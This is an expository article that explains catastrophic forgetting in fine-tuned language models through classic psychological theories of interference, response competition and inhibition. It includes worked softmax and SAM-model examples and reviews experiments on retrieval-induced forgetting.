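# Inhibition and interference as explanations of forgetting in fine-tuned models

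## What it means for a fine-tuned model to forget

Developers usually take a language model that has already learned from a huge body of text and train it again on something narrower, so that it follows instructions, writes better code or refuses dangerous requests. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it often makes the model lose things it had learned before. For example, the model gives wrong answers to questions it used to get right, or no longer writes in a language it once used. Researchers use the term catastrophic forgetting for this loss of earlier abilities or facts when a network trains on something new.

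Psychologists have long disputed why people forget. Some attribute forgetting to interference, in which other learning competes with the old memory or overwrites it. Others hold that some forgetting comes from inhibition, which suppresses the memory or its expression and does not require a stronger competing memory. Both ideas also apply to neural networks. Researchers can copy a network before it starts forgetting and read every connection afterwards, which psychologists cannot do with a person.

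### From weights to words

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given some text, it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write, the software draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It answers questions the same way, because answers are likely continuations of questions.

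The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion of them. Many weights contribute to each answer, and all of them are also used for many other answers, so no weight is set aside for a single fact such as who wrote *A Room of One's Own*.

A model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden representation. These representations change with every new text, while the model's weights stay fixed during use. The model then turns the final hidden representation into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* examines a small model whose final representation has 768 numbers and whose vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The last layer therefore holds 768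 weights for each entry. To compute an entry's logit, the model multiplies each of the 768 numbers by the corresponding weight and adds the products.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The division makes each token's probability depend on all the others. Suppose that after a French prompt only two tokens matter, a French word with a logit of 4 and an English word with a logit of 2. The French word gets a probability of 0.88. Now let some training raise the English logit to 6 and leave the French one alone: the French word drops to 0.12. Or let the training leave the English logit at 2 and push the French one down to 0. The French word again drops to 0.12. Someone who saw only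 the probabilities could not tell these two histories apart.

### What training does to the weights

In training, the model predicts each next token in a text, and the software computes a loss, which is high when the model gave the actual token a low probability. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss. The software moves each weight a little in that direction and repeats the process.

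Pretraining runs this loop from random starting weights over a large body of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. Learning to predict that text also stores grammar, arithmetic and facts about authors in the weights. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on narrower data. A common kind is instruction tuning, which trains the model on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions paired with good responses. Safety training is also fine-tuning. Developers show the model harmful requests followed by refusals, or reward responses that people judge acceptable, and the weights shift until refusals become likely.

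Machine unlearning has the opposite aim from most training. It should make a model behave as if it had never learned certain data. Most methods, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, set out, search for weights that make a weighted sum small:

$$J = \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \gamma\,\Omega$$

Here $L_f$ falls as the model forgets the target data, $L_r$ is the ordinary loss on data the model should keep, and the optional $\Omega$ grows as the weights move from their starting values. The three multipliers set how much each term counts. The simplest choice for $L_f$ is the ordinary loss on the target data with its sign reversed. Researchers call this gradient ascent because training pushes the weights towards worse predictions of those data.

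Pretraining, fine-tuning, safety training and unlearning all adjust the same set of weights, and none of them has an operation that deletes specific knowledge. A change made for a new training goal can alter anything else those weights do.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought the problem to wide attention in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff soon reported it in other networks. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment that gave the problem its name. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 addition sums that involve a one, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+9, until it knew them thoroughly, and then trained it on the sums that involve a two. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the twos, to 1% within ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn two conflicting lists of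 word pairs also forget some of the first list, but they do so gradually.

The network had room for both sets of sums, since it learned them when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them together from the start. It forgot when the sets were taught one after the other, which French traces to the single set of shared weights. Every possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Learning the ones takes the network to a point where those sums come out right. Learning the twos then moves it to another point, and nothing in the procedure requires the ones to come out right there as well. Even a short move can radically disrupt earlier learning, because the space has what French calls "weight cliffs". Designers cannot simply remove the sharing, because it also lets a network generalise from old cases to new cases.

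French writes that the new learning "erased" the old, which describes what the network could no longer do. Its weights may still have held some information about what it had first learned, and psychologists already had tools to investigate this.

### Stored and accessible

People store far more in memory than they can retrieve at any given moment. Koriat (2000) illustrates this with the common experience of failing to recall an acquaintance's name, then remembering it an hour later or recognizing it at once in a list. The standard terms come from *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966). Information is available if it is still stored in memory, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under current conditions.

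Their experiment shows how to separate the two. They played lists of words to 929 high-school students, with the words grouped under category names, such as "four-footed animals" followed by "cow" and "rat". Half the students in each class then wrote down the words they remembered on numbered blank lines, and the other half did so on sheets printed with the category names. On the hardest list, 48 words from 48 categories, the names raised recall by 126%, or 19.8 words on average. Both groups had learned under the same conditions and differed only in whether they saw the category names at the test, so the extra words must have been in memory for both.

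Tulving and Pearlstone found that guessing, such as writing "cow" after reading "four-footed animals", explained little of the benefit of the names. They checked this on the list where the names gave the smallest significant benefit. Students with the names wrote 3.1 more words than students without them. Based on published norms of what people say when they hear a category name, guessing should have supplied only 0.16 correct words among those 3.1, but the actual gain in correct words was more than ten times that. Students who had worked without the names also recalled more when they got them for a second attempt, on all but one of the nine lists.

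If a cue brings a word back, the word was stored all along, but if the cue fails, the word may be gone or may need a better cue. An older test can be used in that case because it does not require the word to be recalled.

Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), asks the reader to imagine someone who learns a poem by heart and cannot recall it half a year later. If that person learns the poem again, it takes less time than it did at first, and less than a new poem of the same length would take, so some part of the first learning must have survived. Later psychologists call this faster relearning *savings*.

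Ebbinghaus measured savings on himself, using series of 13 nonsense syllables so that meaning would not help. He timed how long he took to learn a series and later to relearn it, and expressed the time saved as a percentage of the original learning time. He saved 58.2% after about 20 minutes, 33.7% after a day, and still 21.1% after 31 days. He was his only subject, and he warned that the figures might hold for nobody else. A related set of tests bears more directly on networks. He read some series only 8 or 16 times and did not recognise them a day later, yet their savings followed the same line as those of series he remembered distinctly. Earlier learning can therefore shorten relearning even when a person can report no memory of it.

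Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, applied the test to McCloskey and Cohen's addition network. They rebuilt the network and trained it on the ones for 40 epochs (passes through the whole set), then on the twos for another 40. Accuracy on the ones collapsed as before. They then retrained the network on the ones, mixed with sums involving a three, which it had never seen. After three epochs of retraining, accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3%.

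That jump alone is weak evidence of a surviving memory, because over the first five epochs of retraining the network did about as well on the threes, which it had never learned. Stronger evidence comes from the first 25 epochs, over which the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, while a control network that learned both sets from scratch did equally well on each. The network therefore did retain something of the ones, though less than the headline figure suggests. Any claim of savings in a language model needs a similar comparison with equally difficult material that the model never learned.

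Savings do not always appear. French notes that later work found catastrophic forgetting that was not "shallow" in this way, and he describes a possible case in animals. Rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They shifted back to 40 no faster than they had shifted to 8. One reasonable reading is that learning the new interval had completely erased the memory of the old one.

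### What a lost answer leaves open

Suppose a model trained on both English and French is fine-tuned on English alone, and it now continues French prompts in English. A test of its French would give a score near zero, but that score measures only the model's output. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. After the model stopped producing French, it could still recover the language almost immediately, and it lost that ability only much later.

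Several different changes inside the model would produce that score. In competition, the links from French prompts to French words are intact, but English words now score higher. In overwriting, English training has changed the weights that held the French and damaged those links. Both are forms of interference, because the new learning does the harm. In inhibition, training has built something that suppresses French whenever it would otherwise appear, and that would continue to do so even if the competing English words were removed. A fourth possibility, which has no close counterpart in the old dispute, is that training has shifted many of the model's representations in a common direction and made a whole set of memories inaccessible together.

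Most of these options resemble explanations of forgetting that Ebbinghaus listed as current in his day. Some writers, following Aristotle, thought that later images cover earlier ones, which survive unchanged underneath. Followers of the philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart thought that newer ideas press older ones down until only a disposition to recreate them remains. The philosopher Hermann Lotze thought that memories crumble and lose their parts. These views match the modern accounts only loosely, particularly Herbart's, which mixes competition with something closer to inhibition. Ebbinghaus thought everyday inner experience was too vague to decide between the explanations he listed.

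A developer who wants to restore the model's French needs very little data if competition or inhibition caused the loss, but may need the original training text if the French was overwritten.

Forgetting matters for privacy law because the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased, and a model may have absorbed those data in pretraining. The strictest standard for unlearning compares the result with a model retrained from scratch without the data. As Xu and colleagues define it, exact unlearning requires unlearning and retraining to yield the same distribution of weights, allowing for the randomness in training. Agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough. A refusal to answer doesn't establish removal either. If the model still stores an unlearned address but produces a stronger competing answer, or if something blocks the address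 from being output, a different prompt or a little further training may bring it back.

Safety training is different because developers may accept that a model retains dangerous knowledge as long as it never reveals it. How this protection could fail depends on the mechanism behind it. If training taught a competing refusal that is strong on certain kinds of request, the model may still give the old answer to an unfamiliar kind. Inhibition could block the answer across many phrasings, but if later fine-tuning on harmless data weakened it, the protection could fail for all of them at once.

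## Interference theory in human memory

According to *Rethinking inhibition theory* (2013), competition between memories is still the standard textbook account of forgetting. Much of the evidence for it comes from the A-B, A-C design, in which a person learns one response (B) to a cue (A) and then a different response (C) to the same cue.

Kliegl and Bäuml (2021), in *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition*, give an example of interference. A person studies a list of word pairs that includes "house–rent", then a second list that includes "house–lease". Later the person sees "house" and has to recall "rent". In the control condition, the second list has pairs in which both words are new, such as "earth–round". People typically recall "rent" less often if they have also learned "house–lease". Both conditions include a second list, so the extra forgetting comes from reusing the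 cue.

Retroactive interference occurs when later learning harms earlier learning. Proactive interference is the reverse effect, in which earlier learning harms later learning. *Interference and Forgetting*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of someone who has long known a friend's maiden name and may struggle to recall her married name. Older papers call the two effects "retroactive inhibition" and "proactive inhibition". MacLeod explains in *Interference theory* that psychologists used "inhibition" and "interference" almost interchangeably for decades, so the old names do not imply that anything suppresses the memory.

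### McGeoch's response competition

Until the 1930s, most psychologists thought that unused memories simply fade. John McGeoch challenged this idea in 1932. He argued that time by itself causes nothing, and that an explanation of forgetting must name something that happens as time passes. One of his main pieces of evidence was a 1924 experiment by Jenkins and Dallenbach, in which two students learned lists by day and by night. The students forgot far less after sleeping than after staying awake for the same length of time.

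McGeoch proposed that all the responses a person has learned to a cue compete when the cue appears, and that the outcome depends on their strengths. He also assumed that people learn the responses independently, so learning "house–lease" leaves the link from "house" to "rent" as strong as before. In his account, the person fails to recall "rent" only because "lease" now comes to mind first.

His theory also covered context. People associate a response with their surroundings as well as with the printed cue. Surroundings change, so recall can fail even without a competing response, because some of the original cues are missing. Context should also affect how much two responses compete. MacLeod describes a 1951 test by Bilodeau and Schlosberg, in which people learned two lists either in the same room or in two distinctive rooms. Those who learned the lists in different rooms recalled the first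 list better.

### The case for a second factor

Arthur Melton and J. M. Irwin found a problem with this account in 1940. Their subjects learned a list, practised a second list for varying numbers of trials, and then relearned the first. More practice on the second list caused more forgetting of the first, as McGeoch would expect. But intrusions, in which people gave a second-list word by mistake, became rarer after heavy practice on the second list. They should have become more common if second-list words were outcompeting first-list words.

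Melton and Irwin concluded that competition could not be the only cause of forgetting, and they called the missing cause "Factor X". They suggested that first-list responses come to mind while a person learns the second list, turn out to be wrong, and weaken because nothing rewards them. They called this overwriting process "unlearning", a term unrelated to machine unlearning.

The drop in intrusions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person may think of "lease", recognise that it belongs to the second list, and say nothing. Mensink and Raaijmakers (1988), in *A Model for Interference and Forgetting*, simulated a similar experiment in which nothing weakened the old associations. Their simulated subjects correctly identified second-list words as belonging to that list 46% of the time after 2 practice trials on it, and 87% of the time after 20. Forgetting of the first list rose steadily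 with practice, while intrusions first rose and then fell. Mensink and Raaijmakers note that this rise and fall depends on their choice of parameter values, so the simulation shows only that competition can produce Melton and Irwin's pattern.

Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood tried to measure the second factor directly in 1959. Their subjects learned eight pairs until they got every one right, and then had 1, 5, 10 or 20 trials on a second list with the same cues. At the test Barnes and Underwood showed each cue and asked for both responses. They reasoned that this would eliminate competition, because a person who thought of "lease" first could write it down and go on to "rent". In their view, any first-list response still missing must have grown weaker. Recall of the first list fell as the number of second-list trials rose, and most memory researchers took this as proof of overwriting.

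Barnes and Underwood compared the effect to extinction, in which an animal stops making a response that no longer earns a reward. Extinction makes the animal less likely to respond, but it does not remove the response from memory.

### Recovery and the suppression of a whole list

An extinguished response often returns after a rest, so first-list responses should also return with time. Underwood had already found signs of this in 1948. Five hours after learning, people recalled the second list better than the first. Over the next two days they forgot some of the second list and none of the first, so that they recalled both equally well. In 1954 George Briggs asked people for whichever response came to mind first. First-list responses became rarer while people learned the second list, then more common as time passed.

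If a response returns without further study, the new learning cannot have permanently overwritten it, but such recovery proved hard to reproduce. Koppenaal could not find it in 1963 when he asked people for both responses, and Leo Postman, Karen Stark and Janet Fraser concluded in a 1968 review that it appeared only under specific conditions. They also ran an experiment in which people learned three lists with the same cues and were tested after 2 or 20 minutes. Recall of the third list was lower after 20 minutes than after 2, recall of the second was nearly the same, and recall of the first was higher.

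Recognition tests raised another difficulty for overwriting. Postman and Stark (1969) showed people a cue with four responses and asked which one belonged to it. The wrong options usually came from the same list, so people had to remember the link between cue and response. Those who had learned a second response to the cue did almost as well as the controls. Mensink and Raaijmakers point out that their scores were consistently slightly lower, though the difference was usually not statistically significant. Learning the second response may have damaged the original link, but far less than the recall tests had suggested.

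Postman and his colleagues offered a different explanation, response-set suppression. To give the second-list responses, the learner has to hold back the first-list responses as a group. This suppression persists after the learning ends and then gradually fades. It would lower recall of the first list soon after the second is learned and let it recover later. Recognition would suffer little, because a recognition test supplies the responses that the learner has trouble producing.

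Postman's idea that people suppress a whole set of responses at once is a form of inhibition. It entered interference theory long before psychologists proposed inhibition as a rival account. Its main weakness, as MacLeod notes, was that Postman never specified how the suppression worked. John Anderson and Gordon Bower argued in 1972 that differences in context between the lists participants learned could explain the same results.

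### A model of the search

Verbal theories of this kind were hard to test against each other because nobody could work out exactly what competition alone would predict. Raaijmakers and Shiffrin's *Search of Associative Memory* (1981) supplied a mathematical model, SAM, that made it possible to calculate those predictions. Mensink and Raaijmakers extended SAM to the A-B, A-C experiments.

In SAM a person searches memory with two cues, the word on the page and the current context. Each stored item has a strength of association with each cue. Write $q_i$ for the strength between the cue word and item $i$, and $c_i$ for the strength between the context and that item. The search draws one item at a time, and the chance of drawing item $i$ is

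$$P_{\text{sample}}(i) = \frac{c_i\,q_i}{\sum_j c_j\,q_j + Z}$$

where the sum runs over all the items from the experiment and $Z$ stands for everything else the person knows. The two strengths multiply, so an item needs a strong link to both cues to have a good chance.

Drawing an item is not enough to recall it. The person must also reconstruct the word from what the item contains, which succeeds with probability

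$$P_{\text{recover}}(i) = 1 - e^{-(c_i + q_i)}$$

Sampling depends on an item's strength relative to other items, while recovery depends only on the item's own strength. If recovery fails, sampling the same item again with the same cues will not help. The search continues until it succeeds or reaches a limit, which Mensink and Raaijmakers set at four attempts.

Suppose a person studies two lists of eight pairs. In Mensink and Raaijmakers's simulations, each second of study adds 0.05 to the strength between a cue word and its response, so ten two-second presentations of "house–rent" give "rent" a strength of 1.0. In the full model the strength between the context and each item also grows with study, but for simplicity it is fixed here at 0.2. The product of the two strengths for "rent" is then 0.2. The 14 pairs with other cue words each have a leftover strength of 0.01 to "house", and together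 with a $Z$ of 0.001 they add 0.029 to the denominator. Each two-second presentation of "house–lease" adds another 0.02 to it.

| Presentations of "house–lease" | Chance of sampling "rent" | Recall of "rent", one attempt | Recall of "rent", up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

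The strength of "rent" and its chance of recovery (0.70) are the same in every row. Recall on a single attempt still falls by almost two thirds, because "lease" makes up a growing share of the denominator. Softmax likewise lowers the probability of a French word when only the English logit rises.

The last column helps to explain Barnes and Underwood's result. Extra attempts reduce the harm from a strong rival but do not remove it, since "lease" may come up on each attempt. When Mensink and Raaijmakers simulated the 1959 experiment, they gave the search a fresh set of attempts after it had found one of the two responses. Recall of the first list still fell as second-list practice increased. Asking for both responses does not eliminate competition, so the experiment that had convinced most researchers of overwriting did not establish it, although the simulation does not rule it out. Mensink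 and Raaijmakers aimed to match the direction of the results, not the exact numbers.

SAM also explains recovery without assuming that any association regains strength. The context drifts over time. Just after the second list, it closely resembles the context in which the person learned "house–lease", which gives "lease" an advantage. Later it resembles that context less, so the advantage shrinks and the chance of sampling "rent" rises. The same drift makes "lease" harder to recall after a delay, as experiments on proactive interference usually find.

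Mensink and Raaijmakers reproduced the three-list result of Postman and his colleagues in this way, but they acknowledge picking two delays that matched it. Across all five delays they simulated, recall of the first list dipped before it rose, so an experimenter who tested at the wrong two delays would have seen no recovery. In simulations with two lists, raising $Z$ from 0.001 to 0.01 eliminated recovery. This may explain why laboratories disagreed about recovery, and it means that a failure to find it is only weak evidence against the model.

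Response times give the SAM model better support. Anderson reported in 1981 that people who had extra study to make up for interference recalled as many words as a control group but took longer to do so. In SAM, extra study improves recovery enough to compensate for the lower chance of sampling the target word, but the search still takes longer because it may sample the rival first.

### What the theory predicts

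If competition causes the forgetting, whether a memory seems lost should depend on the cue. Rowland, Bates and DeLosh (2014), in *On the reliability of retrieval-induced forgetting*, stress that in SAM a memory keeps its strength but is inaccessible from a particular cue at a particular moment. Suppose "monthly" is linked to "rent" at a strength of 1.0 and to "lease" at 0.01. Even after 20 presentations of "house–lease", the probability of sampling "rent" would be 0.87 with "monthly" as the cue, compared with 0.32 with "house". Psychologists use words like "monthly", which they call independent cues, to test whether inhibition is needed to explain retrieval-induced forgetting, in which recalling some items makes related ones harder to recall.

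Interference theory also predicts more forgetting when competing memories are stronger or more numerous. Kliegl and Bäuml list several studies in which recall of the first response fell as people practised the second, along with some with conflicting results. In a 1957 paper, Underwood collected experiments that tested people a day after they had learned a list, and found that they recalled less of it the more lists they had learned before. Ebbinghaus had learned a great many lists before measuring his own forgetting, and Underwood thought this had made ordinary forgetting look much faster than it is.

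However, a strong second response does not always impair memory. Kliegl and Bäuml describe experiments in which people noticed during the second list that the response to a cue had changed and recalled the old one. If they remembered the change at the final test, interference could disappear or even turn into a benefit. One explanation is that these people had stored both responses and their order in a single memory, so recalling one helped them recall the other. Competition theory therefore has to explain when two responses form separate memories and when they combine.

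Finally, recall should improve when the competing memory is removed from the search. In the worked example, removing "lease" raises the chance of recalling "rent" on one attempt from 0.22 back to 0.61. If learning "lease" had damaged the link to "rent", removing "lease" would not repair it.

An experiment by Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle (1972), which MacLeod recounts, comes close to removing competing memories. People studied the names of three games on each of four trials. The first three trials used outdoor games and the fourth used indoor games, but people benefited from this change only if someone pointed it out. Recall improved whether they were told before studying the fourth set or only when asked to recall it. The people told at recall had already finished studying, so the hint could not have changed how they stored the words. It gave them a narrower cue that did not fit the nine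 outdoor games.

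## The inhibition theory of human forgetting and its tests

In 1994 Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork published experiments in which recalling some words made people forget others. They attributed this to inhibition, in which a person who tries to recall one word suppresses related words that also come to mind, and those words are harder to recall afterwards. Competition theory can also explain the basic result, and psychologists have been looking ever since for a test that separates the two explanations.

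### Recalling one word and forgetting another

*Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval* (Murayama, Miyatsu et al., 2014) describes the experiment's three stages. People first study pairs made of a category and one of its members, such as "fruits–orange", "fruits–lemon", "drinks–rum" and "drinks–vodka". They then practise recalling half the members of half the categories, often several times each, from cues such as "fruit: or___". After a short delay, they take a memory test on all the words.

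Practice divides the words into three types. "Orange" is an Rp+ item, a word that people practised. "Lemon" is an Rp− item, an unpractised word from a practised category. "Rum" and "vodka", from an unpractised category, are Nrp items and serve as the baseline. People recall Rp+ items best, as expected. Surprisingly, they recall Rp− items less often than Nrp items, although they studied both equally and practised neither. This difference measures retrieval-induced forgetting.

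Murayama and colleagues combined the results of 512 samples from 143 papers. They measured the effect as $g$, the difference in recall divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a $g$ of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.38), which corresponds to about 9 percentage points of recall.

Some of that forgetting happens during the final test. People who see only the word "fruit" tend to write down the practised fruits first, and recalling those makes the remaining ones harder to recall. Psychologists call this output interference. Experimenters can control for it by giving the first letters of each word or by testing the Rp− items first. The forgetting effect was 0.22 (about 5 percentage points) in samples with such a control and 0.50 (11 points) in samples without one. Output interference could come from either competition or inhibition,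 so the controlled samples give a cleaner test of what happened during practice.

It is not clear how long the forgetting lasts. In *Retrieval-induced remembering and forgetting*, Bäuml and Kliegl (2025) report that many experiments found it after a few minutes but not after 24 hours. Murayama and colleagues also found little forgetting after a day or more, but nearly half of the samples tested at that delay had studied text passages, which often show no forgetting at any delay. In the 21 delayed samples that used other materials, the effect was 0.40, as large as in same-day tests.

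### Two explanations and four predictions

According to Anderson's theory, the cue "fruit: or___" brings "lemon" to mind as well as "orange". The person suppresses "lemon" to settle on "orange", and this suppression outlasts the practice. According to competition theory, the harm occurs later, at the final test. Practice has strengthened the link from "fruit" to "orange", so "orange" blocks "lemon", even though the memory of "lemon" is as strong as before. Few researchers deny that competition contributes to the effect, and Anderson accepts that it does. Researchers disagree about whether inhibition also contributes.

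In 2003 Anderson listed four properties of retrieval-induced forgetting that in his view required inhibition:

- *Cue independence.* People should have trouble recalling "lemon" from any cue, including one that they never saw during practice, because they suppressed the memory of the word itself.
- *Retrieval specificity.* Only practice that requires recall should cause forgetting. Reading "fruit–orange" again strengthens the pair but gives no reason to suppress "lemon".
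- *Strength independence.* The amount of forgetting should not depend on how much stronger "orange" became.
- *Competition dependence*, which Anderson called interference dependence. Words that intrude most during practice should suffer most.

Some inhibition theorists think that suppression acts on the link between "fruit" and "lemon", so their version does not predict forgetting with other cues. A failure of cue independence would therefore count against Anderson's theory but not against every inhibition theory.

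### Testing with independent cues

Anderson and Barbara Spellman introduced the independent-cue test in 1995. Their participants studied "blood" and "tomato" under the category "red", and "radish" and "cracker" under "food". Practising "red–blood" should bring other red things to mind, including radishes, even though participants had studied "radish" under "food". Participants later had more trouble recalling "radish" from the cue "food". Practice had not strengthened any link from "food", so "blood" should not have interfered with recall. Other experiments use a new cue at the test. For example, after practising "fruit–orange", participants try to recall "banana" from the cue "monkey".

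Gino Camp, Diane Pecher and Henk Schmidt objected that people may not use the new cue alone. A person who sees "monkey" might remember that the list had fruits on it and silently search through them, and then "orange" could block "banana" as before. They found no forgetting in their experiments with independent cues that pointed to a single word. Anderson answered that a silently added cue gives the person two routes to the word. He argued that this should help Rp− items more than baseline items, so it would hide forgetting instead of creating it.

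Across 67 samples that used independent cues, Murayama and colleagues found an average effect of 0.16, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.24. Cues specific to one word gave almost the same average as category cues, 0.16 against 0.18, so Camp's null result does not reflect the wider literature. But the effect is significantly smaller than with ordinary cues, and an experiment of the usual size will often miss it. The average also covers only published papers and dissertations, and a few unpublished failures would matter more here than for the basic effect. Bäuml and Kliegl overstate the agreement when they write that experiments with independent cues "consistently" found forgetting.

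Recognition tests can also check this prediction. If the experimenter shows the word "banana" and asks whether it was on the list, the person does not have to search through fruits, so "orange" is unlikely to block it. Murayama and colleagues nevertheless found an average effect of 0.32 in 58 samples with recognition tests. In an experiment that Bäuml and Kliegl describe, people judged whether strings of letters were real words, which did not require them to think back to the list. They were slower for unpractised words from practised categories than for baseline words. Some other indirect tests like this have found no effect.

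*Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* (Hulbert and Anderson, 2020) applied the independent-cue test to the A-B, A-C design of classical interference theory. Thirty-two students learned pairs such as "moss–north" and then pairs such as "moss–damp". They practised recalling the second response 0, 1, 6 or 12 times and saw the correct answer after each attempt. On one final test they had to recall "north" from "moss", and on another they had to recall it from "direction–n__", which has no link to "moss" or "damp".

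Practice on the second response lowered recall of the first on both tests, by 17% with the old cue and 12% with the new one. McGeoch's theory of response competition would predict forgetting only with the old cue, "moss". Classical experiments usually trained people by having them attempt each answer before seeing it, as Hulbert and Anderson did. Some of the forgetting that earlier researchers attributed to competition may therefore have been retrieval-induced.

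A second experiment, with 64 students, tested whether the effect required recalling the second response or only strengthening it. Half the students practised recalling it, and the others reread the pairs. Recall practice lowered performance on both tests, while rereading lowered it only when "moss" was the cue. This pattern suggests that performance fell for two separate reasons, inhibition caused by recall and blocking caused by any kind of strengthening. However, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that recall and rereading have different effects.

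### Forgetting without recall

Retrieval specificity has more consistent support from experiments that replace recall practice with rereading. Across the 17 such samples, Murayama and colleagues found an average forgetting effect of only 0.07, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.17. In the best-known experiments, rereading improved memory for the practised words about as much as recalling them did. If competition from the strengthened words caused the forgetting, both kinds of practice should have produced it.

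In *On testing the strength independence assumption in retrieval-induced forgetting*, Raaijmakers (2016) disputes the last step because equal recall does not imply equal strength. Recall practice without feedback strengthens only the words a person recalls, while rereading strengthens all of them a little. Both methods can produce the same average score even when recall practice makes some rivals much stronger than rereading does.

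An example with made-up numbers shows how this works. A category has three words, each with a strength of 0.85, and a person practises two of them. Rereading raises both to 1.5. Recall practice raises one to 5 but leaves the other at 0.85 because the person failed to recall it. Suppose the chance of recalling a practised word of strength $s$ is $1 - e^{-s}$, the formula for recovery in the SAM model. Average recall of the two words is 0.78 after either kind of practice. But the unpractised word's share of the total strength, which was 0.33 before practice, falls to 0.22 after rereading and to 0.13 after recall practice.

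Competition theory can therefore explain why recall practice causes more forgetting than rereading. But it still predicts some forgetting after rereading, a little over half as much in this example. It matches the near-zero average that Murayama and colleagues found only if rereading adds very little strength.

Other researchers have tried to strengthen the practised words without making the unpractised words compete with them. Anderson, Bjork and Bjork reversed the task in 2000, so people saw "fr___–orange" and recalled the category name. People had no reason to suppress "lemon", and they did not forget it. Jeroen Raaijmakers and Emőke Jakab suspected that this task was so easy that it did not strengthen the link between category and word. In 2012 they used words that are less typical of their category, such as "round–ball", and gave no letters of the category name, so people had to complete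 "___–ball". People forgot the unpractised words, although nothing in the task should have made those words compete.

Murayama and colleagues found seven samples with tasks of this kind. The average effect was 0.37, with a wide interval of 0.04 to 0.71 because some experiments found clear forgetting and others found none. Forgetting can therefore follow practice that needs no suppression, at least under some conditions, so inhibition is not the only cause of retrieval-induced forgetting. Inhibition may still play a part when people have to choose among competing words.

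### Does forgetting follow strength?

The most direct test of strength independence is practice that cannot succeed. Some experiments gave people cues such as "fruit: wo___", which fits no fruit. Nobody could recall a fruit, so the practice should have strengthened few links or none. People still forgot the fruits they had studied, with an average effect of 0.28 over 11 samples, about as large as in ordinary experiments that control output interference. Competition theory can explain this only if people strengthened other fruits while they searched, for example by considering and rejecting them.

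Studies that gave feedback also provide evidence against competition theory. Showing people the right answer during practice should strengthen the practised words and, if competition theory is right, increase forgetting of the rest. But in the 43 samples with feedback, the forgetting effect was 0.29, slightly below the overall average.

A third approach compares how much the practised words gained with how much the unpractised ones lost. Murayama and colleagues found that larger gains went with larger losses across experiments that did not control output interference, but found no relation in the 52 samples that did. Several researchers have also looked for a correlation across participants within a single experiment and found none. Inhibition theorists have used these results as evidence that the strength of the practised words does not affect how much of the unpractised ones people forget.

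Raaijmakers tested this argument by simulating experiments in which strength does matter. He used a simplified version of SAM with no inhibition, and each simulated experiment had 32 people and 16 categories of four words. Over 10,000 experiments, practised words gained 12.8 percentage points on average and unpractised words lost 10.2. The correlation between gain and loss averaged only 0.02 and was statistically significant in 6.4% of the experiments, barely more than the 5% expected by chance.

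The correlation disappears because each word is either recalled or not. A person with a 60% chance of recalling a word scores 1 or 0, and with so few words per person, this randomness hides the differences between people. In a version where people differed in how much they gained from practice, Raaijmakers replaced the scores with the underlying probabilities, and the average correlation rose to 0.66. Even when he simulated perfectly correlated probabilities for practised and unpractised words, only 16.8% of experiments produced a significant correlation.

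The lack of correlations within experiments is therefore not evidence against competition theory. The simulations apply less directly to the comparison across experiments, but Raaijmakers points out that competition theory does not clearly predict a correlation there either. The evidence for strength independence comes mainly from experiments on impossible practice and feedback.

### Competition during practice

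Anderson, Bjork and Bjork tested competition dependence in 1994 by comparing common members of a category, such as "banana", with rare ones, such as "guava". Common members come to mind easily, so they should need more suppression, and people did forget more of them. Murayama and colleagues found the same in 12 samples, with an average effect of 0.51 for common members and 0.18 for rare ones. Where experimenters controlled output interference, the effects were 0.49 and 0.00.

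Competition theory can predict a gap in the same direction. Suppose practice doubles the total strength of a word's rivals from 2 to 4. The share of a word of strength 2 then falls from 0.50 to 0.33, a drop of 0.17, while the share of a word of strength 0.5 falls from 0.20 to 0.11, a drop of 0.09. It would be harder for competition theory to explain rare words losing nothing, but the estimate of 0.00 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.39, so it does not show that they lost nothing.

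Murayama and colleagues also report a result that may count against inhibition. Many experiments use categories that people learn only in the laboratory, such as the objects in the house of a burglary victim called Thompson. These objects had no earlier link to the name, so they might be expected to compete less during practice. The average effect in 175 such samples was 0.33, which did not differ significantly from the average in the other samples.

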